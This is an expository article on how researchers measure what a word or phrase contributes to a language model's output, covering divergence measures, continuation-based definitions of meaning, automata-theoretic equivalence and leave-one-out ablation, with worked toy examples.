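# Characterising what a word or phrase contributes to a language model's behaviour

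## What a phrase can do to a language model, and how change is measured

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes a probability for every small piece of text that could come next. A chatbot such as ChatGPT picks a next piece according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the reply is complete. The probabilities depend on the whole text so far, so a few extra words in a request can change the reply, though not always in the way a reader of those words would expect.

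Researchers can study how a phrase changes a language model's behaviour without assuming that the phrase means to the model what it means to a person. The functional meaning of a phrase is its effect on a given model's behaviour. Its semantic content is what competent speakers of the language take it to state, refer to or imply. The two may well coincide for a particular phrase and model, but researchers need to check. For example, a user who asks a chatbot for a pancake recipe might add "in one sentence". A reader understands this as a request for a one-sentence recipe, but finding out what it does to the model requires observing the model's behaviour.

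### From text to probabilities

Models work on tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary. The five models studied in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) have vocabularies of 33,000 to 152,000 tokens. A common word is usually one token, but a rarer word may be split into several. *Exposing the Unsaid* (2026) gives the example of "bakery", which can be split into "_bak" and "ery".

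The model looks up an embedding for each token, which is a vector (a list of numbers) learned in training. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates the vector at every position with information from the positions before it. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. *Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) examined Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model with 28 layers and activations of 3,584 numbers each. The model uses the final activation at the last position to compute the next-token distribution, which gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, with all the probabilities adding up to 1.

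Software usually produces text by sampling, which means drawing each token at random according to the distribution. A setting called temperature adjusts the draw: values below 1 sharpen the distribution in favour of the most probable token, and values above 1 flatten it (*Before and After Temperature*, 2026). At zero, the software always takes the most probable token. Each token drawn is added to the text that determines the next distribution, so a single word choice can reshape what follows (*A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, 2025).

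The same request can yield many different replies, so *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026) treats a reply as one draw from a random variable. Someone who asks for a recipe once with the phrase and once without it cannot tell whether a difference between the two replies comes from the phrase or from chance.

The prompt is all the text that the model receives before it begins its reply. In most chat products, it starts with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from whoever runs the service, followed by the user's message. *Word Importance Explains How Prompts Affect Language Model Outputs* (Hackmann, Mahmoudian and colleagues, 2024) gives "Answer concisely and always suggest using Python" as an example of a system prompt. A phrase such as "in one sentence" could appear in either the system prompt or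 the user's message.

### Size, direction and content

People who report that a phrase "matters" to a model often conflate three questions: how much the output changed, in which direction it changed (towards shorter replies, say, or a different dish), and whether the change fits the phrase's meaning. For the recipe, a fitting reply would be exactly one sentence long and still be a recipe. A reply that switched to French and ran to five paragraphs would show a very large effect that didn't fit the phrase at all. If the reply shrank from twelve sentences to four, the change would be in the right direction, but the reply would still be too long.

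Yan and colleagues put hints of a user's race, gender or age into a conversation (a mention of Kwanzaa, for instance) and then asked the model for five film recommendations. They compared plot summaries to measure how much the recommendations had changed, and separately counted how many of the five titles were associated with the hinted group. They needed both measures because recommendations can change a lot without becoming more stereotyped.

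A prompt can also shift a model's answers in the opposite direction from what its wording suggests. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave three small models pairs of sentences and asked whether the first entailed the second, contradicted it, or did neither. They varied only the prompt. A prompt that stressed contradiction raised the share of actual contradictions that Qwen3-4B identified from 81% to 97%, but one that stressed entailment made Mistral-7B answer "entailment" less often, by 4.6 percentage points. Recording only whether the answers changed would miss this difference in direction.

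The clearest mismatch between a phrase's content and its effect comes from *One Token Away from Collapse* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers appended trivial bans, such as "Do not use any commas in your response", to ordinary questions. In their opening example, the ban cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's reply from 685 tokens of structured text to 297 tokens of flat prose. Across three models and eight such bans, the restricted replies kept on average only 49.8% of the factual claims in the unrestricted ones, although nothing in the meaning of a comma ban requires fewer facts. Llama could write at length under the restriction, since it kept 96% of the length when it answered freely first and then rewrote the answer to comply. Versions of the models without instruction tuning (the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) showed only small and inconsistent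 effects, so the same phrase's functional meaning differs between the tuned and untuned versions of a model.

### Putting a number on the size

Suppose only three tokens could begin the recipe. Their probabilities, invented for this example, form a distribution P when the prompt includes "in one sentence" and a distribution Q when it does not.

| Next token | With the phrase (P) | Without it (Q) | P × ln(P/Q) |
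|---|---|---|---|
| "Whisk" | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.659 |
| "Sure" | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| "Here" | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.161 |

The last column adds up to about 0.50, and that sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of P from Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

This measure is the average logarithm of how many times more probable the phrase made each token, taken over tokens drawn from the model with the phrase present. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A log-probability is the logarithm of a probability, so 0.6 becomes −0.51 and 0.2 becomes −1.61. If two log-probabilities differ by one nat, one probability is about 2.72 times the other. A difference of half a nat is a factor of about 1.65. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and one nat is 1.44 bits.

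KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first, so exchanging P and Q in the example raises it to 0.58. It also becomes infinite if a token has some probability under P and none under Q. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) notes that model APIs typically return log-probabilities for at most the top 20 tokens, so a token that drops off one list appears to have zero probability and can dominate the measurement.

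Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) avoids both troubles by comparing each distribution with their average, M:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

Here M is 0.4, 0.3, 0.3. The KL divergence of P from M is 0.133 nats and that of Q from M is 0.117, so the JSD, their mean, is 0.125 nats. JSD is the same whichever distribution comes first and never exceeds ln 2, about 0.693 nats, so the toy phrase produces 18% of the largest possible change. Some papers, such as *AdaSD* (2025), also take the square root and call it the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0.35 here. In bits the maximum JSD is 1 rather than 0.693, so a JSD of 0.3 is hard to interpret without its unit.

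JSD does not measure the direction of a change. If another phrase, "with full details", moved the probabilities from the P column to the Q column, its JSD would also be 0.125. Garcia-Lorite and Merino similarly note that JSD measures the magnitude of a change, not whether the change is desirable. To find the direction, one has to look at the probabilities of individual tokens. "Whisk", for example, gained 0.4, and "Here" lost 0.4. This takes less work than a vocabulary of 100,000 entries suggests. In the high-divergence cases that Yan and colleagues inspected, 20 tokens accounted for over 90% of the JSD.

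The divergence also doesn't account for synonyms. If the phrase had moved probability from "Whisk" to "Beat", the divergence could have been just as large, even though the pancakes would be the same. Garcia-Lorite and Merino address this by grouping whole replies by meaning before they compare distributions. This helps, but it brings human judgement about meaning into a measure that was supposed to avoid it.

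### Effects that appear later in the reply

Comparing only the first token of the reply takes little compute, but it can miss nearly all of a phrase's effect. Suppose the model opens with "Sure" 95% of the time whether or not the user wrote "in one sentence", and the probabilities of all other first tokens are also unchanged. The JSD at that point is zero. A dozen tokens later, the model reaches the full stop after the first sentence of the recipe, where it can either continue or emit the special token that ends the reply. Suppose the ending token has probability 0.9 with the phrase and 0.02 without it. If we count all other tokens as a single alternative, the JSD there is 0.48 nats, more than two thirds of the maximum.

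In practice, first tokens tend to be uninformative. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, analysed replies to grade-school maths problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's most probable first token had an average probability of 0.65 and was usually a generic opener such as "First", "Let" or "To". Uninformative first tokens have also caused problems in multiple-choice testing, where evaluators used to take the most probable first letter as the model's answer. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared that letter with the answer in the written reply and found that the two disagreed in as many as 66% of cases for Llama2-7b-Chat. The rate was 13% for the 70-billion-parameter version, so the 66% figure is weak evidence about any current system. But the mismatch arises because some replies open with a pleasantry or a refusal, which can happen with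 any model.

Changing a single token can affect what a model writes 200 tokens later. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. They took a stretch of this working, replaced its first token, kept the next 199 tokens unchanged, and let the model continue. When "To" replaced an opener such as "Okay" or "Alright", the smallest model's remaining working fell from an average of 1,461 tokens to 419, while its accuracy fell only slightly, from 88.6% to 86.3%. They then computed the JSD at every position and found that the most sensitive 10% of positions accounted for roughly 69 to 82% of the total. Although this experiment changed the reply, whereas adding "in one sentence" changes the prompt, in both cases a researcher who checks one position chosen in advance will probably pick one where the effect is small.

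### Scoring a whole response

The usual remedy is to fix a response and ask how probable the model makes all of it. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it, and logarithms turn the product into a sum:

log P(response | prompt) = Σ log P(token *t* | prompt, tokens before *t*)

No sampling takes place. The researcher feeds the response in, token by token, and reads off the probability of each one, a procedure known as teacher forcing. (*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) describes it as a way of training models, where the same sum serves as the quantity to maximise.)

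In the toy case, the phrase makes "Whisk" three times as probable, which adds 1.10 nats to its log-probability, and the ending token 45 times as probable, which adds 3.81. If the phrase doesn't affect the tokens in between, the whole response "Whisk flour, milk and eggs and fry the batter in butter", including its full stop and ending token, gains 4.9 nats. This makes it 135 times as probable with the phrase as without it, whereas measuring only the first token would give a factor of three.

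This kind of score also picks up effects that don't appear in the text. Mishra and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s in a laboratory. The question also mentioned the laboratory's floor area. The model gave the correct answer, 36.0 J, whatever the area, but the log-probability of that answer was 1.03 nats lower with a floor of 80 m² than with one of 10 m², making it little more than a third as probable. In half of 140 such problems, at least one change to an irrelevant detail lowered the correct answer's log-probability by at least 0.5 nats. The largest drops occurred when the irrelevant value was close to the correct one. In one problem, mentioning a torque of 6.9 N·m from an unconnected system lowered the log-probability of the correct answer, 6.928, by 10.03 nats.

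The method measures the change for only one response. The phrase "in one sentence" might raise the probability of a thousand other one-sentence recipes without affecting this one. Each extra token also lowers the total log-probability, so researchers who compare responses of different lengths often use the average per token, as in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025). But averaging hides differences between tokens. One token accounts for most of the pancake sentence's gain of 4.9 nats, which becomes 0.35 nats per token when averaged over the sentence's 14 or so tokens.

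A compromise is to keep the fixed response but compare entire distributions at each of its positions. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, delete one sentence from a set of source documents and sum the JSD over all tokens of the original answer. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) uses the mean and the maximum instead of the sum. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) averages KL divergence over the response only, because including positions inside the prompt would dilute the result. If a phrase's effect is concentrated in a few positions, as Liu and colleagues found, the phrase will rank high by the maximum and low by the mean.

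When a company's interface returns no probabilities, researchers can still sample many replies to each prompt and measure the text. Hackmann and colleagues did this for instructions such as "Give a detailed answer", measuring word count. Their score averages the absolute difference in word count, so a word that lengthens replies by 50 words gets the same importance score as one that shortens them by 50. For a phrase like "in one sentence", one would want to keep the sign of the difference to show whether replies got shorter.

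Researchers can study a phrase's effect by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to continuations with and without it. They can also replace the phrase with other words or remove it and see how the output changes, though removal raises the question of what, if anything, should stand in its place. Gradients estimate how the output would respond to a very slight change in the phrase's embedding. Other methods measure how the phrase changes the model's activations, or add and subtract that change to see how the model's behaviour responds. Researchers can also ask the model to describe the phrase's effect, but its report is not a direct observation of that effect.

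## Defining a phrase's meaning by what the model expects to follow

A phrase's effect on continuations could be evidence about its meaning or the meaning itself. Linguists and philosophers defended versions of the second view long before language models existed, and since 2021 several groups have restated it in terms of next-token probabilities.

### Distribution, use and change of context

In 1954 the linguist Zellig Harris proposed that words appearing in similar contexts in speech and writing have similar meanings. Linguists call this the distributional hypothesis. Harris's example was "oculist" and "eye-doctor", which appear in nearly the same sentences, whereas "lawyer" does not fit many of them. J. R. Firth summarised the idea in 1957 as "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". An obvious weakness is that "hot" and "cold" also appear in similar contexts, despite having opposite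 meanings.

Ludwig Wittgenstein took a wider view in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), writing that for a large class of cases the meaning of a word is its use in the language. Use in this sense includes what people do. When his builder calls "Slab!", the assistant brings him one, and a record of which words occur near "slab" would leave out the assistant's action.

Dynamic semantics, a branch of formal linguistics, comes closest to the idea of functional meaning. In 1978 the philosopher Robert Stalnaker described the context of a conversation as the set of possible situations that the participants have not yet ruled out. Asserting "it is raining" removes the situations in which it is not raining. For Stalnaker, the sentence still had an ordinary content, which explained this change. In 1982 and 1983, Irene Heim identified the sentence's meaning with the change itself, as a function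 that takes the context before the sentence and returns the context after it. This helps to explain why order matters. "A dog came in. It sat down" makes sense, but in the reverse order "it" has nothing to refer to.

Kapustin and Kapustin (2015), in *Modeling meaning*, sketched a similar computational scheme. They represent a system's knowledge as a region in a space of properties, and a phrase's meaning as an operation that turns the region before the phrase into the region after it. Someone has to write each operation by hand. The one for "very", for instance, squares a degree, so something that is fast to degree 0.7 is very fast to degree 0.49.

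Harris's approach also had a practical limit, because most long phrases never appear in a collection of real texts and the rest appear only a few times. A language model gives probabilities for the continuations of any text, including text nobody has written before.

### Scoring every continuation

Liu, Trager and colleagues (2023), in *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models*, define the meaning of a text *s* for a model as a function, M_s, that gives every possible continuation *t* a score. If the tokens of *t* are a₁ to a_m, the score is the geometric mean of their probabilities:

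M_s(t) = [P(a₁ | s) × P(a₂ | s a₁) × … × P(a_m | s a₁ … a_{m−1})]^(1/m)

A two-token continuation with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. The logarithm of the score is the average log-probability per token. Two texts have the same meaning under this definition if their functions assign the same score to every continuation.

Nobody can write out M_s in full, because it has infinitely many entries. But researchers can estimate how far apart two texts *u* and *v* are:

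d(u, v) = E |log M_u(t) − log M_v(t)|

E stands for the average over continuations, half of them sampled after *u* and half after *v*. Suppose the model produces one continuation after each text, with these scores:

| Continuation | Score after *u* | Score after *v* | Absolute difference in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.223 |
| Second | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.693 |

The distance is the mean of the last column, about 0.46 nats per token, so a typical token is about 1.6 times as probable after one text as after the other. Over a 20-token continuation, a gap of that size compounds to a factor of about 9,500.

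The absolute value stops the two continuations from cancelling each other out, which would have halved the result. Tokens within one continuation can still cancel, because the formula averages over them before taking the absolute value. If *u* makes one token twice as probable and the next half as probable, the continuation adds nothing to the distance. Averaging also dilutes an effect confined to a single token, as with the pancake sentence.

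In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues sampled 20 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each text in a pair, and scored all 40 after both texts. They found that 10 to 20 continuations of 10 to 20 tokens gave most of the benefit of larger samples, measured by agreement with people's ratings of how similar two sentences are. A sample of that size can still easily miss a rare continuation on which two texts differ greatly. The continuations also need to come from the texts being compared. When the researchers saved computation by reusing 20 continuations of randomly chosen sentences, the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.75 to 0.49 on their validation set.

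### How closely the distance matches human judgement

The main test used seven benchmarks of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. The researchers ranked the pairs by distance and computed the rank correlation with the ratings, multiplied by 100. A score of 100 would mean the two rankings were the same, and 0 would mean they were unrelated. The table gives average scores for Falcon-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters.

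| What the researchers measured | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Distance between the two sentences' continuations | 65.7 |
| Probability of one sentence as a continuation of the other | 47.5 |
| Probability of the two sentences joined together | 33.5 |
| Similarity of next-token distributions, averaged over each sentence | 24.5 |
| Similarity of next-token distributions after each sentence | 22.4 |

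The last row is low because first tokens tend to be uninformative. The second row is low because a sentence can naturally follow another without meaning the same thing.

Larger models mostly matched people's judgments better. The average score was 49.3 for GPT-2 and 66.6 for LLaMA-33B, though LLaMA-13B scored slightly below the smaller Falcon. SimCSE, a model trained specifically to compare sentences, scored 76.3. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence of how closely a current model would match people's judgments.

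Changing the distance formula made little difference on one of the benchmarks, where LLaMA-13B scored 70.6 with the formula above and 69.7 with a symmetric version of KL divergence, which other researchers use to compare whole prompts. The output can also be an image instead of text. *Conjuring Semantic Similarity* (2024) compares sentences using Stable Diffusion, which generates images from descriptions, and reports an average of 64.0 on the same seven benchmarks.

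Small additions to the text made a much larger difference. The researchers had added a full stop to any sentence that lacked one. Without these full stops, LLaMA-13B's average fell from 65.3 to 58.9, because a sentence with no full stop, such as "The dog ate the bone", can still continue. When they instead added "This sentence implies" after each sentence, the average rose to 77.8, higher than SimCSE's.

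Images and captions showed a similar effect. The vision-language model LLaVA usually described a picture when given one, but when given the caption it continued the text, often unpredictably. When a request to describe the image was added to both, the correlation with human ratings rose from 57.1 to 67.6. The distance therefore reflects both what a text is about and what kind of text could come next. This is not a defect for functional meaning, since both affect the model's behaviour, but it makes a large distance between two phrases weak evidence that they differ in semantic content.

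### Using the order of scores to test entailment

Unlike distance, entailment is not symmetric. "Cody, the neighbour's dog, is barking" entails "A dog is barking", but not the reverse. To capture this asymmetry, Liu and colleagues place M_v below M_u if every continuation scores lower after *v* than after *u*. Real texts never satisfy this condition exactly, so they compute an overlap by taking the lower of the two scores for each continuation, then check whether M_u or M_v is closer to it. If M_v is closer, they conclude that *u* entails *v*.

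In the worked example, the overlap has scores 0.4 and 0.1. Its distance is 0.11 from M_u and 0.35 from M_v. M_u is closer, so by this test *v* would entail *u*.

The stronger sentence is said to accept more continuations because whatever follows from "A dog is barking", such as "Therefore, I can't sleep", also follows from the sentence about Cody. The opposite argument looks just as natural, since "It is a stray" could come after "A dog is barking" but not sensibly after the sentence about Cody. In Stalnaker's picture, too, the stronger assertion leaves fewer situations open. Liu and colleagues accept that some continuations fit only the weaker sentence, and rely on consequences being common enough to outweigh them.

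The results suggest that a model's continuations indicate the direction of entailment, but only weakly. In each pair of test sentences, one entailed the other, and the task was to identify which. Predictions based on LLaMA-13B's continuations were correct for 63.6% of pairs, or 65.9% with symmetric KL divergence, compared with 50% for guessing. The task was also easier than recognising entailment, because the method always gives a direction and cannot identify pairs in which neither sentence entails the other.

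### Texts as states of a machine

The idea that a text is equivalent to its possible continuations has an exact counterpart in automata theory, the mathematics of simple machines that read symbols one at a time. Take a lamp that starts off and obeys two commands: "flip", which switches it to the other state, and "off". Call a sequence of commands acceptable if it leaves the lamp lit. The sequences "flip" and "flip off flip" are then equivalent, because any further commands that make one acceptable also make the other acceptable. Formally, two prefixes x and x′ are equivalent for a set of acceptable sequences L if, for every continuation w,

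xw is in L exactly when x′w is in L.

If a machine with finitely many states can recognise L, then by the Myhill-Nerode theorem these equivalence classes are the states of the smallest such machine. The lamp has two states, and the history of commands affects the future only through which of them the lamp is in. Liu and colleagues show that if a language model's scores were all 0 or 1, M_s would be such a state.

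Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned the theorem into a test in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained models on turn-by-turn directions from taxi rides in Manhattan, where the true states are street intersections. A model should allow the same onward routes after any two routes that end at the same intersection, and at least one different onward route if they end at different intersections. The models' next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time, but they did badly on both tests. A map reconstructed from their outputs included streets with physically impossible orientations, and their route-finding broke down when the researchers introduced detours.

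Their toy example shows why next-token checks missed this. In a variant of Connect-4, players drop discs into seven columns until the whole board is full, and a move is illegal only if its column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random still makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Two boards may differ in a way that matters only once some column fills up. The sampling method has the same problem, because twenty continuations of twenty moves would usually be legal from both boards and so show no difference between them. Ten to twenty samples can therefore be enough to estimate an average distance but far too few to establish that two texts are equivalent.

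### A phrase in the middle of a text

The prefix definition assumes that the text under study comes first, so it doesn't work for a phrase such as "in one sentence", which often has words on both sides. In the lamp example, the command "off" changes nothing at the very start, so as a prefix it is equivalent to no command at all, but after "flip" it turns the lamp off.

Automata theorists handle this with a stricter relation, the syntactic congruence. Strings u₁ and u₂ are congruent if, for every preceding string s and every following string t, s u₁ t is acceptable exactly when s u₂ t is. This holds if and only if, from any given state of the smallest machine, both strings lead to the same state. The meaning of a string in mid-sequence is then a function from states to states, which is Heim's proposal applied to a machine.

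Liu and colleagues define the corresponding function for a language model as the score of the phrase together with its surroundings:

M̄_u(s, t) = M(s u t)

This is harder to work with than M_s because a model generates text forwards only, so it cannot sample the words that might come before a phrase. For single words, the researchers took up to 100 paragraphs containing the word from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. People wrote these contexts, so the model supplied only the scores.

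They used the scores to decide which of two related words was more general, as "animal" is more general than "dog". Across 166 pairs, accuracy was 12.7 to 18.1 percentage points above chance, depending on the model. The more specific word is expected to have lower scores here, whereas the more specific sentence was expected to have higher scores in the entailment test. The expectation here is based on sentences like "The dog is barking", which remains acceptable when "animal" replaces "dog". But "Any dog is an animal" remains acceptable when "German Shepherd" replaces "dog", which suggests the opposite, so which word scores higher depends on which kind of sentence is more common. M(s u t) also includes the probability of the word itself, so a rare word scores lower in most contexts whatever it means, and the test may partly measure how common the words are.

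A researcher who wants to know what "in one sentence" does in one particular request needs much less than this. The rest of the request supplies s and t, so the researcher can compare the model's continuations of the whole prompt with and without the phrase. The result holds for that request, but the phrase may have almost no effect in another that already asks for a short reply.

### Two other formal definitions

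Bradley, Terilla and Vlassopoulos (2021), in *An enriched category theory of language*, reached a similar definition from category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies objects through their relations to one another. Their objects are texts, and the relation between two texts x and y is π(y | x), the probability that y extends x. In their illustration, "red" extends to "red firetruck" with probability 0.02, to "red idea" with probability 0.00001, and to "blue sky" with probability 0, because "blue sky" doesn't contain "red". They define the meaning of "red" as the function that assigns each text its probability of extending "red". The Yoneda lemma, which states that an object's relations to all others determine it completely, justifies defining meaning this way.

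The construction also includes logical operations on meanings. The "or" of two meanings gives each text the higher of its two probabilities. The "and" gives it the lower, which is the same operation as Liu and colleagues' overlap. In the simplest version, without probabilities, "red" implies "blue" in the context "French flag" if every text that contains "French flag" and "red" also contains "blue".

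The definition is hard to apply to a real model. Under the formula for the version with probabilities, a single text without "blue", such as "The French flag has a red stripe", reduces the implication to zero, however improbable the text is. Language models give some probability to practically every text, so almost every implication would be zero.

The second problem is that synonyms share few if any continuations, because a continuation of "oculist" has to contain the word "oculist", and hardly any continuation of "eye-doctor" does. Bradley and colleagues turn probabilities into distances by taking negative logarithms. This puts "red firetruck" 3.9 nats from "red", but it puts any two texts infinitely far apart if neither extends the other, which would include Harris's pair of near-perfect synonyms. Liu and colleagues avoid both problems because they compare only what comes after the texts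 and measure how far a relation is from holding.

*Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) defines a meaning as a class of equivalent sentences. A function assigns each complete sentence to a class, and all the sentences in a class have the same meaning, so the definition readily allows exact synonyms that share no words. A fragment such as "in one sentence" has no meaning under this definition unless somebody treats it as complete, and that meaning is only provisional.

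The definition also depends on where the classes come from. Soatto and colleagues argue that they must come from outside the text, for instance from people who rate or rank sentences. In their view, a model trained only to predict tokens contains no meanings, because there is nothing left to predict once a sentence has ended. Later that year, two of them, Liu and Soatto, were among the researchers who extracted meaning representations from such models. The later method lets text continue after the full stop and uses the continuations in place of the human raters.

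### Synonyms and the choice of model

Under M_s, exact synonyms are possible in principle but almost never occur. Probabilities vary continuously, so almost any edit shifts some of them, if only in the sixth decimal place. "In one sentence" and "in a single sentence" would therefore count as different in meaning.

Treating two texts as synonymous when their distance is below a tolerance, say 0.05 nats, doesn't sort texts into groups, because A can be within 0.05 of B, and B within 0.05 of C, while A and C are 0.08 apart. *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (2024) avoids this problem by grouping the next-token distributions first. For example, all distributions with the same most probable token could form one group. Two texts are then equivalent if their distributions fall into the same group immediately and after every further string of tokens. If this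 leaves finitely many classes of text, a finite machine can reproduce the model's behaviour up to the chosen grouping.

Park and Choi (2026), in *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models*, make the choice of what counts fully explicit. Texts x and x′ are equivalent for a given model if

ρ(f(x; c)) = ρ(f(x′; c)) for every context c in Γ,

where f is the behaviour under study, ρ extracts the feature of interest, and Γ is a chosen range of contexts. For the pancake request, f could be the reply at temperature zero, ρ the number of sentences in it, and Γ a set of recipe requests. "In one sentence" and "in a single sentence" might well be exact synonyms in this sense, even if the recipes differ in wording. The researcher has to decide in advance which differences matter, so the resulting synonymy is partly a fact about the question.

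These equivalences can also change when the model learns something new. Park and Choi taught models a broad arithmetic rule, which the models often extended to a group of cases held back from training. When the models then learned that this group was an exception, they often changed their answers to other cases too, even though the training data included reminders of the original rule.

All of these measures depend on the model being measured. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) uses this dependence to compare models by fixing the responses in advance and comparing the log-probabilities each model assigns to them. If a phrase's functional meaning differs between two models, there is no fact about which meaning is right.

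In a commercial chatbot, the measured meaning of a phrase depends on the hidden system prompt as well as the model. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (2024) finds that an observer can work out a standard model's internal state from its outputs when the model receives only visible text, but generally cannot when there is a system prompt that the observer cannot see. The company can therefore change the effect that a user measures by editing the hidden instructions, without changing the model.

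## Experiments that remove the phrase

The most direct way to find out what a phrase does is to take it out and see what changes. The change in output when one word or phrase goes and everything else stays is its leave-one-out effect. If f stands for whatever the researcher measures, such as the number of sentences in the reply or the log-probability of a fixed response, then

leave-one-out effect = f(prompt with the phrase) − f(prompt without it)

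Researchers also use these effects to test other measures, and to check whether words that a model calls irrelevant really are.

### Running the comparison

To test what a phrase contributes to a request such as "Give me a pancake recipe in one sentence, please," a researcher first holds everything else constant: the exact model version, the temperature, the system prompt and the rest of the message. A commercial chatbot's hidden instructions may change during the experiment, so alternating requests with and without the phrase reduces the risk of mistaking such a change for an effect of the phrase.

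Next, the researcher chooses a baseline, which is whatever replaces the phrase in the "without" condition. They then either sample several replies to each version or compute the log-probability of one fixed response under both. With a fixed response, the sign of the measured effect can depend on which version the model was given when it wrote that response. Removing the phrase will usually make a one-sentence recipe that the model wrote with the phrase present less probable, and a long recipe that it wrote without the phrase more probable.

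Finally, the researcher repeats the procedure with other requests, since the effect may differ from one to the next.

### What else changes when the phrase goes

No baseline removes only the phrase.

| Baseline | What the model receives | What changes besides the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "Give me a pancake recipe, please." | The prompt is shorter, and later tokens move forward |
| Mask | "Give me a pancake recipe _, please." | A stray symbol appears, and the grammar suffers |
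| Neutral phrase | "Give me a pancake recipe when you can, please." | The new phrase may have an effect of its own |
| Blocked attention | The original tokens, but the rest of the text cannot draw on the phrase | The remaining tokens keep their positions, with a gap between them |

Deleting a three-token phrase moves every later token three positions earlier. A model's calculations depend on position, so this shift could contribute to the measured effect. In the pancake request, the shift affects little more than the word "please" and the reply. If the phrase were at the top of a 2,000-token prompt, nearly every token would move.

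Blocking attention to a token removes its influence without shifting the positions of the other tokens. Attention is the step in each layer where a position collects information from earlier ones, in proportions that add up to 1. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, set a token's proportion to zero in every layer and rescale the rest. The result is exactly what the model would compute with the token deleted and all the other tokens left at their old positions. This requires access to the model's internals, so it doesn't work through a company's interface.

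Deleting a word can also change what the remaining words mean. Deleting "Answer" from "Answer concisely and always suggest using Python" leaves "concisely and always suggest using Python", where "concisely" seems to describe how to suggest things. The leave-one-out effect of "Answer" therefore includes the change in the role of "concisely". Replacing a phrase with a neutral one, instead of deleting it, keeps the grammar intact, but neutral phrases are hard to find. For example, "When you can" might make the model reply more casually.

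A general objection to these experiments is that models learn from mostly grammatical text, and removing words can produce text unlike anything in the training data. The output may then change because the model handles strange text badly, which could make a word look important even if it contributed nothing in particular.

The objection is strongest for single words inside a sentence and much weaker for a phrase such as "in one sentence", because people often ask for pancake recipes without that phrase. Training data from the web also contains plenty of typing errors and fragments, so models have been trained on some broken text. Researchers can partly test how much the objection matters in a given case by computing the log-probability of the shortened prompt, which will be unusually low per token if the text is unlike the model's training data. They can also try several baselines, such as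 deletion, an underscore and two neutral phrases. If all of these give about the same effect, the baseline probably isn't responsible for it. If the effects differ, no single number describes what the phrase contributes.

### Averaging over the words that could have stood there

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid both the gap and the arbitrary substitute. They leave the token's position in place and treat its content as unknown. Their score for the token at position μ of a prompt p, given a response r, is

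A = log [P(r | p) / P(r | p with the token at μ unknown)]

To compute the denominator, they put every token in the vocabulary into the position, find the probability of the response each time, and take a weighted average. Each token's weight is its probability given the rest of the prompt, including the words after it. A language model predicts each token only from the ones before it, so the researchers obtain the weights with Bayes' rule. They multiply each token's probability given the earlier words by the probability of the later words given that token, then rescale the products to add up to 1.

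Suppose only three words could fill the gap in "in ___ sentence(s)", with these invented numbers:

| Word | Weight | Probability of the response | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "one" | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.040 |
| "a" | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.018 |
| "two" | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.002 |

The average is 0.060, so the score for "one" is ln(0.08/0.06), or 0.29 nats. Implausible words have almost no weight, which largely answers the objection about strange inputs.

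However, the score cannot exceed −log of the actual token's weight, because the average includes that token and so can never fall below its weight times P(r | p). If the rest of the prompt makes a word 95% certain, the word scores at most 0.05 nats, even if replacing it would transform the reply. This is reasonable for a measure of how much information the word adds to the rest of the prompt, but misleading for someone who wants to know what would happen if they changed the word.

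The calculation also takes a lot of compute. A literal implementation scores the response once for each of perhaps 100,000 tokens, and a phrase of three unknown tokens would have 100,000³ possible fillings. Shilpika and colleagues applied the score to single tokens, in 7 prompts and 8 models.

### An early study of single words

Hackmann and colleagues used the underscore baseline in their 2024 study of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama2-13B, both long out of date. They added an instruction to the end of system prompts such as "You are a nurse", then replaced one word at a time with an underscore. For each version, they generated three replies at temperature 1 and scored each reply on word count, Flesch reading ease (a formula based on word and sentence length), and similarity to a chosen topic. Researchers can choose scores to look for a particular kind of effect. For example, "Prefer technical terms"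 should lower reading ease, whatever it does to length.

A test of the method compared the effect of each whole instruction with the highest score of any single word in it. The two correlated positively for every combination of model, instruction and text score. This is a modest result, since an instruction with a large effect has to contain some words that contribute to it.

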